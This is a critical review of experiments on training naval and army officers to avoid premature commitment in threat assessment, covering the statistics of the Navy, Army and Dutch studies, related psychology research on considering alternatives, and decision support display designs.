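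At Newport, U was 0.911 among trained officers and 1.042 among controls. At Monterey, it fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Cohen and colleagues report this as a 41% fall, but the drop of 0.09 is 29% of the starting value. They appear to have divided by the final value instead. They made the same mistake with the Newport figures, reporting a 13% difference as 14%.

Even with the right percentages, consensus is poor evidence of accuracy. Several people aboard Vincennes agreed that the airliner was an F-14. Students who have just discussed the same examples with the same instructor may also agree because they now share the instructor's assumptions.

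### The Army experiment

The Army officers took a written test about the invasion of Arisle, a fictional island, by its neighbor Mainlandia. After reading background material on the invasion and the US response, they worked through problems that each set out some facts and an assessment based on them. They wrote what was good or bad about the reasoning and rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the next page, they read new information on the same subject, some supporting the assessment and some opposing it, then did both again.

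In one problem, the officers learn that Arisle's elected governor is popular and has good relations with an American mining company. The assessment is that most of the population opposes the takeover and will generally support a US invasion. The officers then learn that a radical nationalist party has drawn large crowds and that nobody has reported any civilian defiance of the invaders.

The training left out the quick test and the story template, so the experiment is a test of part of the Navy course's content.

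Cohen and colleagues trained all the officers at one post and drew all the controls from another, so any difference between the two posts could look like an effect of training. A test before the training helps to detect such differences, but eight controls are too few for it to do so reliably. The controls had served longer on average, and in each test they had about 40 minutes for four problems, while the trained officers had about the same time for six. Both differences may have favored the controls.

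The researchers excluded six of the 43 officers. Four had received only the written materials, one had missed the first test, and one, a control, had rushed the second test to get to an appointment. These reasons are sensible, but excluding one control matters more when there are only nine.

#### Arguments

Cohen and colleagues measured the number, quality and relevance of the officers' arguments and, separately, how closely the officers' ratings matched an expert's. They did not measure the arguments' accuracy, although their abstract states that trained officers "generated more accurate arguments" than controls.

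Trained officers wrote an average of 2.3 arguments per page, compared with 1.6 for the controls, but the difference was not significant (p = .133). Two experts rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The averages were 3.13 for trained officers and 2.75 for controls, but this difference was not significant either (p = .061). Both differences favored the training, and with so few controls, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

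In 1994, while the study was still in progress, Freeman and Cohen named the number and quality of arguments as their measures. They added that they were "not satisfied that this approach will net strong results", because it is hard to detect the effects of a brief course on complex thinking.

The best evidence that training improved the officers' arguments is that a smaller share of their statements was irrelevant. Of the trained officers' statements, 25% were neutral, neither supporting nor opposing the assessment, compared with 39% of the controls' (p = .010). However, the controls' percentage comes from 74 statements by eight people, and the statistical test treated each statement as independent, so one control who often wrote irrelevant remarks could have affected the result considerably.

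The researchers had also predicted that trained officers would write more arguments against the given assessment. Such arguments made up 44% of the trained officers' statements and 37% of the controls', but the difference was not significant.

Officers who had written the most arguments before training gained the most from it (p = .021). Cohen and colleagues had worried that experienced officers' habits would interfere with new methods, but this result suggests that a 90-minute course can add to the skills of people who already reason well. It gives less reason to expect much improvement among officers with the weakest skills.

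#### Ratings

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each officer's ratings with those of a retired lieutenant general. They subtracted the difference between the two ratings from 5, so an exact match scored 5. Trained officers did significantly better on two of the eight problems that both groups answered:

- On the problem about Arisle's population, trained officers averaged 4.32 and controls 3.63 (p = .026).
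- On a problem about the enemy's air and naval support, trained officers averaged 3.73 and controls 2.13 (p = .039).

Only four controls answered each of these problems. If training had no effect and the eight results were independent, two or more of them would be significant by chance about 6% of the time. The results were not fully independent, since the same officers answered several problems.

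Cohen and colleagues have good reason to emphasize the problem about the population, because the general correctly predicted that training was most likely to help there, which is more convincing than an explanation found afterward. They asked him before they analyzed the ratings, and he chose that problem because it depended on questioning an assumption.

But the same problem is the only one on which trained officers were significantly less confident overall. The researchers defined confidence as the distance of a rating from 3, the midpoint of the scale, which meant "don't know". For each group, the average confidence and average accuracy add up to 5:

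- Trained officers: 0.679 + 4.321 = 5
- Controls: 1.375 + 3.625 = 5

The expert's own answer is 3, or "don't know", so the improvement in accuracy and the drop in confidence both reflect officers moving closer to that answer after training. The answer is reasonable, because people can admire their governor without welcoming an American invasion. But a course that only made officers more hesitant would have produced the same improvement.

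The problem about air and naval support counts against that explanation, since the trained officers endorsed the assessment there more firmly than the controls did. The assessment was that the enemy had no naval support available and too little air support on the island. The officers then learned that the enemy was finishing an airstrip on another island, gathering its warships, and moving fighter and attack aircraft to bases along the coast. The general strongly agreed with the assessment before and after this information. The controls were much more doubtful, and the trained officers changed their ratings less than the controls did (p = .040).

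If the general was right, the training kept officers from overreacting to forces that had not yet arrived. A more cautious planner might think the new information deserved more weight and that the trained officers were clinging to a doubtful assessment. The officers' accuracy score depends on accepting the general's opinion. The other expert, an Army reserve major, differed from him by an average of more than a point across the problems, a larger gap than the 0.7-point advantage training gave on the problem about Arisle's population.

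#### Beliefs that moved both ways

Cohen and colleagues tested whether training corrected both holding on to a hypothesis too long and dropping it too soon. They compared officers who first agreed with an assessment with those who first disagreed, looking at how each group changed its ratings after reading the new information.

On three problems, officers who had agreed with the assessment lowered their ratings after receiving new information, while those who had disagreed hardly changed theirs. The researchers described this as a disconfirmation bias, a tendency to give too much weight to evidence against one's earlier view. A simpler explanation may be that the new information on these problems generally counted against the assessment, and officers who already disagreed had less room to lower their ratings.

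Training appeared to reduce this tendency on two of the three problems, including the one about air and naval support. In the other, officers rated the assessment that the island's air defenses should have little impact on US air operations, then learned that the defenders had shot down an advanced US fighter and that another was missing. Trained officers who had agreed with the assessment at first were less ready to give it up than controls who had also agreed, and the trained group's ratings were closer to the general's. Neither effect of training was significant.

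The opposite happened on a problem about enemy troops spread thinly around the coast. The assessment was that US forces could easily stop them from reinforcing one another. The officers then learned that most of the island had good roads and that the enemy might have kept a company with helicopters in reserve. Controls tended to read this information as support for what they already believed, while trained officers were more willing to change their minds. This effect was significant (p = .037).

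Cohen and colleagues interpret the results as showing that training helped officers judge when an explanation of conflicting evidence was plausible, so they kept good assessments and dropped bad ones, which was the aim of the course. They conclude that training did not push officers toward either keeping or abandoning their views. On all three problems, the trained officers ended up closer to the general.

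The evidence is too weak to establish it. Each problem had about four controls, divided into those who first agreed and those who first disagreed, so each control average represents one to three people. Random differences among so few people would also move the results in one direction on some problems and in the other on the rest. The researchers could not do the analysis on three further problems because one of the four groups they needed was empty.

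They also found no overall difference between trained officers and controls in how much new information changed their ratings. This is mildly reassuring, since the course could have made officers overreact to every new report, but an experiment with eight controls could have missed a fairly large difference.

### Threats to the findings

#### Questions that ask for the taught behavior

The Navy test required officers to do what the course had taught, such as listing conflicting evidence and alternative assessments. Participants in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants, so the trained officers might have written more only because they knew what the researchers hoped to see.

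Cohen and colleagues wrote the questions this way to deal with that problem. They argue that the questions made the desired behavior equally clear to everyone, before and after training and in the control group, so any remaining difference should reflect skill. The argument is sound about whether officers knew what to do, but trained officers could still have tried harder after spending 90 minutes or more with people who valued these lists.

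Officers were asked in the test booklet to look for contrary evidence, a prompt they would not have in a combat center. The test can therefore show that trained officers find more of this evidence when asked, but not that they look for it unprompted. However, the questions may have made the training seem less effective than it was, because they encouraged the control group to criticize their assessments too.

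A better test would have been to ask officers only what they thought and what they would do, then count how often they raised doubts on their own. The Army test came closer, since the developers asked what was good or bad about the reasoning without requesting alternatives or conflicting evidence. Its results for the number of arguments were also weaker, but that may be because the control group was small.

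#### No clock and no actions

The simulated aircraft stopped approaching while officers answered the questions, so the officers could think without using up time they needed to defend the ship. The experiments therefore cannot show whether they would have stopped thinking soon enough. This is a serious gap because the Navy course included a segment on when to stop thinking.

The officers also could not test a contact's intent by changing course, sending a warning or illuminating it with radar, as the coordinator did with the slow aircraft from the direction of Iran. Trained officers might have gained more in a test that let them act on their doubts, or they might have waited too long, but neither effect can be measured when the scenario is paused.

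#### The expert's standard

The person who designed the Navy test scenarios also supplied the correct answers and rated the quality of the arguments. He had the advantage of knowing what he had meant each contact to be doing. But the researchers had put events into the scenarios to exercise the skills the course taught, so the tests may have favored those skills more than most encounters at sea would. The standard for correct answers would have been stronger if several officers with no role in the project had assessed the contacts independently.

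#### Many comparisons

Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. A strict correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The 1998 summary covers eight measures at Newport apart from the officers' opinions of the course, which gives a threshold of about .006. The result for contingency planning (p = .005) still passes, but those for conflicting evidence (p = .015) and agreement with the expert do not. At Monterey, the increases in arguments, conflicting evidence, explanations and alternatives all pass easily, but there was no control group, so they could partly reflect practice.

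The two experiments do support each other on conflicting evidence. The amount that officers identified rose by similar percentages in both, and Newport had the controls that Monterey lacked. The increase is therefore less likely to be due to chance than it would seem from judging the Newport result alone against the corrected significance threshold.

The Newport experimenters also varied the training from group to group, and they taught officers in classes of five or six, so twenty controls would fill only about four classes. One unusually tired or talkative class could have affected several officers' answers at once, but the statistical tests treated each officer's answers as independent.

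#### No later test

Officers at Newport and the Army posts took the final test on the day of the training. The Newport officers were visibly tired by then, and Cohen and colleagues take the positive results as a sign that the training works even under poor conditions. Officers at Monterey took the final test in the session after their last lesson. Because all the tests came so soon after training, the experiments can't show what an officer would remember on watch months later.

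Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in the Army study and recommended research on how long the effects last. Of the 29 officers they trained, 26 thought the methods might be useful in the field, but only 19 said the training had influenced how they approached the test they had just taken. Several found the lesson on surprising events too complex to apply.

Measuring critical thinking was still a problem after the experiments. Riedel and colleagues report that participants at a December 2000 Army workshop, where Cohen presented his work, listed valid measures of critical thinking among the main needs for future research.

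## Independent tests and rival findings from psychology

Researchers outside the program have tested its ideas. A Dutch group taught a version of the course to military officers and gave a control group the same amount of practice. Psychologists have studied the course's techniques separately, usually with students: explaining a hypothesis, thinking of reasons it could be wrong, arguing against a colleague, and comparing rival hypotheses. The evidence supports criticizing an explanation more strongly than it supports building one, and it suggests that an officer who builds a story about an attack may believe it more strongly as a result.

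### The Dutch field studies

The controls at Newport did not work through the training scenarios, so extra practice could explain the trained officers' advantage. Helsdingen addressed this problem in *Training Complex Judgment* (2008) by giving the trained and control groups the same practice scenarios in two studies with the Dutch armed forces.

| | Air Force study | Naval study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Commanding ground-based air defenses | Defending a frigate against aircraft and ships |
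| Participants | 16 officers, with an average of 3.7 years in the work | 16 officers and petty officers, with an average of 10.2 years at sea |
| Practice | Six paper scenarios of 45 minutes each | Two paper scenarios and two in a realistic simulator, about two hours each |
| Test | Two paper scenarios | One simulator scenario resembling the practice and one with a new setting and different kinds of events |
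| Graders | The scenario leaders, who knew the design and who had received the training | Outside experts who did not know the study's purpose |

Helsdingen calls the naval participants Air Force officers in one paragraph, probably by mistake, since the study took place at the Navy's operational school.

In both studies, a supervising officer matched participants on tactical education and experience, then randomly chose one member of each pair for the training. The trained officers learned to create a story, test it, evaluate it and apply the quick test. Their handout replaced the crystal ball with a devil's advocate, who told them their story rested on faulty assumptions and asked for another story that explained the same observations.

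All the officers thought aloud during practice, but the two groups got different feedback. Instructors asked the trained officers open questions, such as what the enemy intended or whether another explanation could fit. They told the controls whether an assessment or decision had been right. The trained officers therefore had both a method and an instructor who questioned their reasoning, and the questioning might have helped just as much without the method. Helsdingen acknowledges that the studies cannot show which part of the instruction produced any benefit.

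#### What improved

In the Air Force study, only the contingency plans clearly improved. In the test, the trained officers' plans received a median grade of 4.5 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), and the controls' plans received 1.5 (p = .03). The difference is large, but 4.5 is still a poor grade. Trained officers did not do significantly better at handling information (p = .25), arguing for their assessments (p = .11) or choosing actions (p = .24). The graders also knew who had received the training, which could have influenced the grades.

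The naval study had more independent graders, and its results showed a different pattern. The table lists the p-values for the difference between groups in each test.

| Measure | Scenario resembling the practice | Scenario unlike the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Handling information | .74 | .02 |
| Argumentation | .41 | .04 |
| Time management | .49 | .02 |
| Team skills | .12 | .03 |
| Quality of actions | .52 | .07 |
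| Contingency plans | .42 | .11 |

In the unfamiliar scenario, the trained officers had a median score of 3 for time management on a four-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the controls. For argumentation, the medians were 3 and 2. Helsdingen concludes that the training gave officers a deeper understanding that they could apply to new problems. That would be valuable, since officers most need to think critically in unfamiliar situations.

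The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The training had a significant effect in one scenario and not in the other. But this does not show that it helped more in the first, and Helsdingen did not report a test of that difference. She also assigned graders to scenarios by expertise, so different people may have graded the two scenarios.

The samples were also too small for the number of comparisons. With eight pairs, an exact test cannot give a p-value below 2 × (1/2)⁸ = .008, even if the trained officer does better in every pair. The naval study included 18 comparisons, six during practice and six in each test, so a strict correction would lower the significance threshold to about .003, which no result could have met. The naval participants also worked in two-person teams, and one partner's performance could affect the other's grade.

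#### Better reasoning or better decisions?

The graders judged mostly what officers said aloud, and some of their criteria closely matched the course. For example, the time management grade covered whether an officer considered the impact of mistakes and knew when to think longer, which the quick test teaches. The naval graders didn't know about the training, but trained officers had spent days practicing this kind of talk, so they could have earned better grades without judging the situation any better.

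The quality of actions comes closest to measuring good decisions because it included agreement with an expert's solution, but the difference in this measure was not significant in either study. In the abstract of their 2010 article, Helsdingen and colleagues report that the training in the naval study benefited both decision outcomes and processes. In the thesis, however, the two outcome measures were actions and contingency plans, and neither improved significantly in that study.

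Contingency planning is still one of the better-supported benefits of the course. It improved in the Air Force study, as it had at Newport, and the direction of the naval result was not enough to contradict it. *Training critical thinking for tactical command*, a conference paper on similar Dutch experiments, also reports more and better contingency plans. Members of trained teams were also more inclined to explain to one another how they saw the situation.

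### When to ask the questions

An officer can question an assessment while making it or review it afterward. *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning* (Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2011) compared the two in a laboratory with 120 students. The students read short descriptions of crimes and rated from 1 to 100 how urgently the police should deal with each one. The correct answer depended on whether the victim was dead or injured, whether the crime was a burglary or a violent attack, and whether the offender had a gun. The students had to work this out from feedback on 32 practice cases.

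Half of the students saw the cases in an orderly sequence, in which at first only one of the three facts changed at a time. The others saw them in random order. Within each half, some students answered questions before every two or three cases, some answered similar questions afterward, and some had no questions. The questions asked, for example, how two cases differed and whether the difference affected their priority. All the students then judged traffic offenses, which followed new rules. The table shows how far, on average, their estimates were from the correct answers.

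| Order of practice cases | Questions before | Questions after | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 17.8 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Random | 16.6 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

Questions beforehand reduced the average error by 19% after orderly practice, and questions afterward reduced it by 25% after random practice. Badly timed questions made no significant difference. Shuffling the cases without asking any questions reduced the error by 24%. An instructor could therefore get a similar benefit by mixing different kinds of contacts in practice, which takes no extra class time.

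The results for confidence are less encouraging. Students also marked how far from their estimate they thought the correct answer might be. During orderly practice, those who answered questions beforehand gave an average margin of 8.8 points, compared with 13.3 for those who had no questions. The two groups' errors were about the same, at 18.5 and 18.2 points, so the questions had made students more certain but no more accurate. The researchers had expected the questions to make students less certain by helping them notice what they did not know.

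The questions in this experiment helped students find the rule behind a set of cases, whereas the crystal ball in the Navy course helps an officer find the assumptions behind a single judgment. The students who answered questions, unlike the others, had also read an introduction to critical thinking. The result for confidence is still a warning to instructors that prompts meant to encourage doubt can have the opposite effect.

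### The Army's web course

The US Army later developed a critical-thinking course based on a different theory. *Critical Thinking Training for Army Officers Volume Two* (Fischer, Spiker and Riedel, 2009) treated critical thinking as slow, deliberate thought, which psychologists contrast with fast, automatic judgment. The recognition/metacognition model describes how someone checks and repairs an assessment. Fischer and her colleagues instead tried to predict when a person would start thinking critically, based on the task, the material, and the person's experience and attitudes.

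They tested some of the predictions on 26 psychology students, who read nine paragraphs about research studies. The students were told to understand a paragraph, judge it or just identify its topic. The measures included how long the students took and how often they questioned whether to believe what they read. Conflicting, disordered or uncertain material prompted more critical thinking, and graduate students did more of it than undergraduates. Paragraphs with more substance did not prompt more questioning, and under some conditions prompted less. Students who enjoy thinking were no more likely to think critically.

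The finding about conflicting material agrees with the recognition/metacognition model and suggests the same weakness. A false report that fits what an officer already believes, such as the report that Flight 655 was descending, creates no conflict, so a course needs another way to prompt him to question it.

Fischer and colleagues also surveyed 18 Army officers at Fort Hood, who rated all 13 groups of critical-thinking skills as at least sometimes important in battle command. The researchers used the answers to help choose eight skills for the course. The survey supports the choice of skills but does not show that the lessons work.

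A training company's web page, *validation of the model*, reports controlled studies in which trained Army officers made significantly fewer unjustified inferences than controls and were better at separating what a text stated from what they had inferred. The Navy course taught the same distinction, so these results are relevant to its effects. But the page gives no sample sizes or figures, and interpreting written information is easier than assessing an aircraft that may be attacking.

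A standardized test would make it easier to compare such courses, but the available ones have serious weaknesses. Fischer and colleagues cite reliability figures of only .57 and .61 for two versions of the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. Scores on that test also correlated at .72 with those on the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for graduate school, so the California test may largely measure general academic ability.

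### Considering the opposite

The crystal ball exercise has better support from basic psychology than any other part of the course. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published two experiments in which people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and estimated the chance that they were right. In one experiment, listing reasons for and against both answers before choosing brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. In the other, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against it improved the fit between confidence and accuracy.

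The result fits the idea that people have usually already thought of the reasons for their view. An officer may therefore learn little from reviewing why he thinks an aircraft is hostile, but having to explain how he could be wrong makes him consider something new.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar remedy in 1984. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting the opposite. Without special instructions, people on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better, and their views became more extreme. Telling participants to be as objective as possible did not help. The bias disappeared when participants were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had gone the other way.

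These experiments support a specific exercise over general advice to keep an open mind. The Navy course could also add a question based on Lord's instruction. An officer who dismisses a Mode III reply because an attacker might send any code could ask whether he would have accepted a Mode II reply as evidence of a military aircraft. If so, he is applying a stricter standard to evidence he does not like.

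#### Does it help to know that you are wrong?

The crystal ball technique is stronger than asking an officer to consider the opposite, because the officer is told that his conclusion is certainly false. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found some support for this use of certainty. People who explained an event as if it had definitely happened gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, than people who explained an event that might happen.

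In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a closer test, on the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. They had 178 students evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it, such as listing its disadvantages. The experiment did not measure whether the students' confidence became more accurate, and reducing confidence is useful only if it was too high.

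Vowels (2008), a dissertation on decision training, found weaker effects. Some participants practiced counterfactual thinking, or imagining how events could have gone differently. The training was minimally effective overall, although some comparisons showed a large shift away from the options designed as traps. Participants' need for closure, the desire to reach a definite answer, predicted their decisions better than the training did. Some officers may therefore commit early because of a lasting preference that a short course does little to change.

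#### When the search for alternatives backfires

Asking for too many explanations can strengthen the original belief. In experiments that Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker published in 2002, people read about an event and listed either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. Those who listed ten found it hard and then considered the actual outcome more inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

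An instructor using the crystal ball repeatedly rejects an explanation and asks for another, so trainees who run out of ideas may conclude that they were right all along. Sometimes they will be, but the difficulty of finding another explanation also depends on how much they know and how tired they are. The instructor could reduce the risk by stopping after two or three good explanations or supplying some himself. Nobody has tested how many explanations work best for officers judging a contact.

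### Explaining a hypothesis can make it more convincing

A more serious objection to story building is that people generally become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining how it could be true, or just imagining that it is. Derek Koehler found this in a 1991 review of the relevant experiments. In one of these experiments, which Lee Ross and colleagues published in 1977, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Even after the researchers told them that nobody knew what had happened to the patient, they judged the event they had explained to be more likely.

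Koehler argued that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily treat it as true, which changes how they see the problem, what evidence they notice and how they interpret ambiguous facts. The effect lasts after they stop assuming the hypothesis is true, because it is hard to return to a neutral view.

The STEP cycle begins with such an explanation. If Koehler is right, building a story about an attack should make an aircraft seem more threatening to an officer, even if he has learned nothing new about the aircraft. A detailed hostile template could strengthen the effect by helping him produce a fuller story.

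The course's designers can reasonably reply that STEP also has the officer look for weak assumptions in the story, while participants in the typical explanation experiment only explained the hypothesis. In the search-and-rescue scenario at Newport, trained officers were less likely than controls to judge the contact hostile, which is some evidence against the objection.

Stephen Hoch found in 1984 that when people listed reasons both for and against a prediction, the reasons they listed first had more influence on their judgment. An officer who builds a story in which a contact is hostile, and only then looks for problems with that story, may therefore not fully undo its effect.

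Edward Hirt and Keith Markman provided the most useful evidence on how to avoid this problem in three experiments published in 1995. People explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias toward the first as long as the second was plausible, even if it was not the direct opposite of the first. Explaining a contact as a lost friendly aircraft or a late airliner could therefore help an officer as much as arguing in general that it is not hostile.

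In the STEP cycle, an officer builds a second story only if he finds the first one hard to believe. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that he should build at least one other plausible story before deciding how believable the first one is. The classroom exercises on search and rescue, harassment and lost aircraft already teach the necessary skill. The change would make the process take longer, so an officer with a minute left might have time for only a one-sentence alternative.

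A simple, direct test would be to ask officers to estimate the probability of an attack before they build a hostile story, after they build it, and after they test it. If the estimate rises and then returns to its starting level without new evidence, the later steps are correcting the effect. If it stays high, the course is contributing to the premature commitment it was meant to prevent.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

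The team version of the course taught crew members to act as one another's crystal ball. This resembles devil's advocacy, in which a group assigns someone to argue against its preferred view. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original position.

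One possible reason is that people take an argument less seriously if they know the speaker is playing a role. They may also feel they have dealt with the opposing case once someone has presented it, even if only as a formality.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar difference in 2002 with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Some groups had members who preferred different options from the start, and some had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from choosing mainly information that supported their preferred option. Still, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation.

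These findings cast doubt on some of the Dutch and Navy methods, though to different degrees. The devil's advocate in the Dutch handout was only a prompt for an individual's thinking, so the evidence about group discussion may not apply to it. An officer who routinely plays the critic in a combat center is closer to the advocates in Nemeth's experiments, and the captain may learn to ignore him.

The course also taught leaders to announce the gaps and conflicts in their assessments, which encourages people with real doubts to speak. Research on dissent supports this part of the course better. The officer aboard Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" apparently had a real doubt, so what the crew needed was a routine for checking it.

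### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which might seem an obvious alternative to building a single story. In this method, developed by Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency, an analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and items of evidence in a table, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like the Navy course, the method is meant to make people look for evidence against their preferred view.

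Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it in 2019 with 50 intelligence analysts, whom they randomly assigned to use the method or not. The task had a correct answer based on probabilities, so the researchers did not have to rely on an expert's opinion. Analysts who had learned the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

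Later work was no more favorable. Christopher Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin reported in 2020 that the method did not improve accuracy and made people's probabilities less coherent, for example less likely to add up to 100%. In a book published the same year, Martha Whitesmith found no reliable reduction in confirmation bias.

The analysts' results don't show that the Navy course fails, because it works differently from Heuer's method. His method tends to treat each item of evidence separately, while the course uses a story to connect the items and show which assumptions they share. But both assume that people judge better when they follow a procedure for finding contrary evidence. The analysts' results show that professionals can learn such a procedure, carry out only part of it and end up no more accurate. The Navy course's developers measured how much contrary evidence officers found,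 but such a failure can't be detected from that measure alone.

Karvetski and his colleagues also tried a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule. It did not improve accuracy either, and people still had trouble with evidence that was not independent, such as two silences with the same cause. This supports Cohen's argument that officers cannot reliably do Bayesian calculations at their consoles, but it does not directly support his alternative.

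Statistical processing helped much more. In a 2018 paper on analysts' probability judgments, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%. A ship's crew could try something similar by asking several people for separate estimates before they discuss a contact. Averaging would help less if those people had all heard the same false report.

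### Remembering to do it

Like the tests of the Navy course, most of these experiments prompted people to think of alternatives and measured the effect soon afterward. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge tested whether 290 graduate students would apply their training without being prompted. The students played a training game designed to reduce confirmation bias, either before or after they worked on a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They did not know that the case tested the training. Those who played the game first were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis.

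This is encouraging evidence that people can apply such training to a new problem without a reminder. However, the students had far more time than a combat center allows, and the game was different from the Navy course. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet examined whether training against cognitive biases has lasting effects. They found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, 11 of which used games, and only one that adequately tested transfer to a different setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

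The Dutch officers took their tests within days of the training, and Helsdingen listed long-term effects among the questions left for larger studies. Researchers could test the Navy course's long-term effects by adding an ambiguous contact to a routine exercise several months later, without telling the officers it was a test, and recording whether anyone looked for a second explanation.

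## Decision support displays, alone and combined with training

A display such as the San Diego laboratory's decision support system (DSS) can show officers the evidence on every watch, while course training depends on their remembering to use it. In an experiment with eight experienced teams, officers who had the prototype displays picked out important contacts sooner and were more likely to take defensive action in time. The experiment did not establish whether the displays kept anyone from firing on a harmless aircraft.

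The designers were responding mainly to the lapses of memory and attention in the laboratory's baseline experiment, but they built one panel specifically to counter premature commitment.

### The track profile, response manager and priority list

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* describes six modules on a single screen. The upper half was for quick decisions about one contact. The lower half held more detailed evidence about that contact and a list of all contacts that needed attention.

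The track profile is a graph of a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship. It shows the contact's past and current positions, so an officer can see at a glance whether an aircraft is climbing. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line. The profile also outlines the area from which the contact could launch a weapon and the area the ship's own weapons can reach, which shows the officer whether either could hit the other.

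The response manager sits next to the profile and uses the same distance scale. It has a bar for each action that the rules of engagement or the ship's orders call for, such as issuing a warning, illuminating the contact with radar or readying the ship's defenses. The ends of each bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would be effective, and a pointer moves as the contact approaches. Suppose the bar for a warning runs from 40 to 20 nautical miles. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers that distance in two and a half minutes, and the pointer's position shows the officer how much of that time is left.

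The priority list ranked up to ten contacts by urgency and gave the next action and the latest alert for each. It was meant to keep officers from overlooking one contact while they dealt with another.

Another module, the comparison to norms, used colored squares to show how well eight features of a contact matched those of a typical threat. An officer could move the cursor over a square to learn, for example, that a radar signal came from an F-1 fighter that might carry Exocet missiles. Otherwise, he would have had to ask the electronic warfare operator. Morrison and colleagues report that officers did not like the module much or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. This was surprising because the interviews with Aegis crews had suggested that officers judge most contacts by matching features. Perhaps officers preferred to recognize a pattern from the profile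 themselves.

The next version, DSS-2, filled two touch screens and added a map. Shading along the coast marked the limit of territorial airspace, which could help officers avoid the common baseline error of warning aircraft still in their own country's airspace. Officers could also switch the display to the viewpoint of another friendly ship to see whether that ship might be the target. This would help them consider why an attacker would choose their ship and not another, a question in the critical-thinking course's template.

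### The basis-for-assessment panel

The "basis for assessment" panel is the one most relevant to premature commitment. For a given assessment of a contact, such as "threat", it lists the evidence for and against, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer must make to accept the assessment. The officer can then look at the same contact under a different assessment.

A panel for Flight 655 might have contained entries like these:

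| Part of the panel | Possible entries under "threat" |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | The aircraft took off from an airfield that Iranian F-14s use. It is heading for the ship and has not answered warnings. An operator has reported a Mode II reply. |
| Evidence against | The aircraft is climbing, is inside a commercial airway and is sending out no radar signals. |
| Missing information | Nobody has seen the aircraft or spoken to its pilot. |
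| Assumptions | The Mode II reply came from this aircraft and not from another one at the airfield. The aircraft carries a weapon that can hit a ship. |

Officers who notice an assumption can look for a way to check it. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, an officer realizes he is assuming a contact is armed and sends a friendly aircraft to look. Aboard Vincennes, noticing the first assumption in the table might have prompted someone to ask how the operator had obtained the Mode II reply.

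The panel covers roughly the same gaps, conflicts and doubtful assumptions that officers look for in the recognition/metacognition model. The panel's designers started from a different theory, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's account of how people construct explanations from evidence. They also had some experimental support for showing people what they do not know. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Martin Tolcott and F. F. Marvin, in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when their displays made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit.

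The panel's main limitation is that its designers must decide in advance what it can contain. Hutchins and colleagues assume a fixed set of possible conclusions, with each piece of data pointing to one of them, but real evidence often fits several. For the coordinator watching the slow aircraft from the direction of Iran, the missing IFF reply could also mean that someone forgot to turn on the transponder. The panel could have shown that explanation only if a designer had thought of it. In the crystal ball exercise, officers have to come up with explanations that are not on any list. The panel could therefore complement the course by keeping known doubts visible while the course helps officers think of new ones.

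An officer might also judge an assessment by counting the entries on each side, which would mislead him when several entries have the same cause. The panel cannot correct false data either. If an operator enters a mistaken Mode II report, the panel lists it as evidence for a threat, although the officer will see it beside the evidence that the aircraft is climbing.

### Why the designers left the decision to officers

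Morrison and colleagues wanted the system to "support rather than aid (automate)" decision making. They decided it should not filter or extensively process the data, and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

Hutchins and colleagues explain this choice with a distinction from human factors research. A command display gives an instruction, such as "engage", without the reasons for it. A status display shows the situation and lets the user decide what to do. An officer given only the instruction would have to work out the reasons for it before he could responsibly act, since a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which status displays gave people a more accurate understanding of a system. In the laboratory's own early trials, officers also wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

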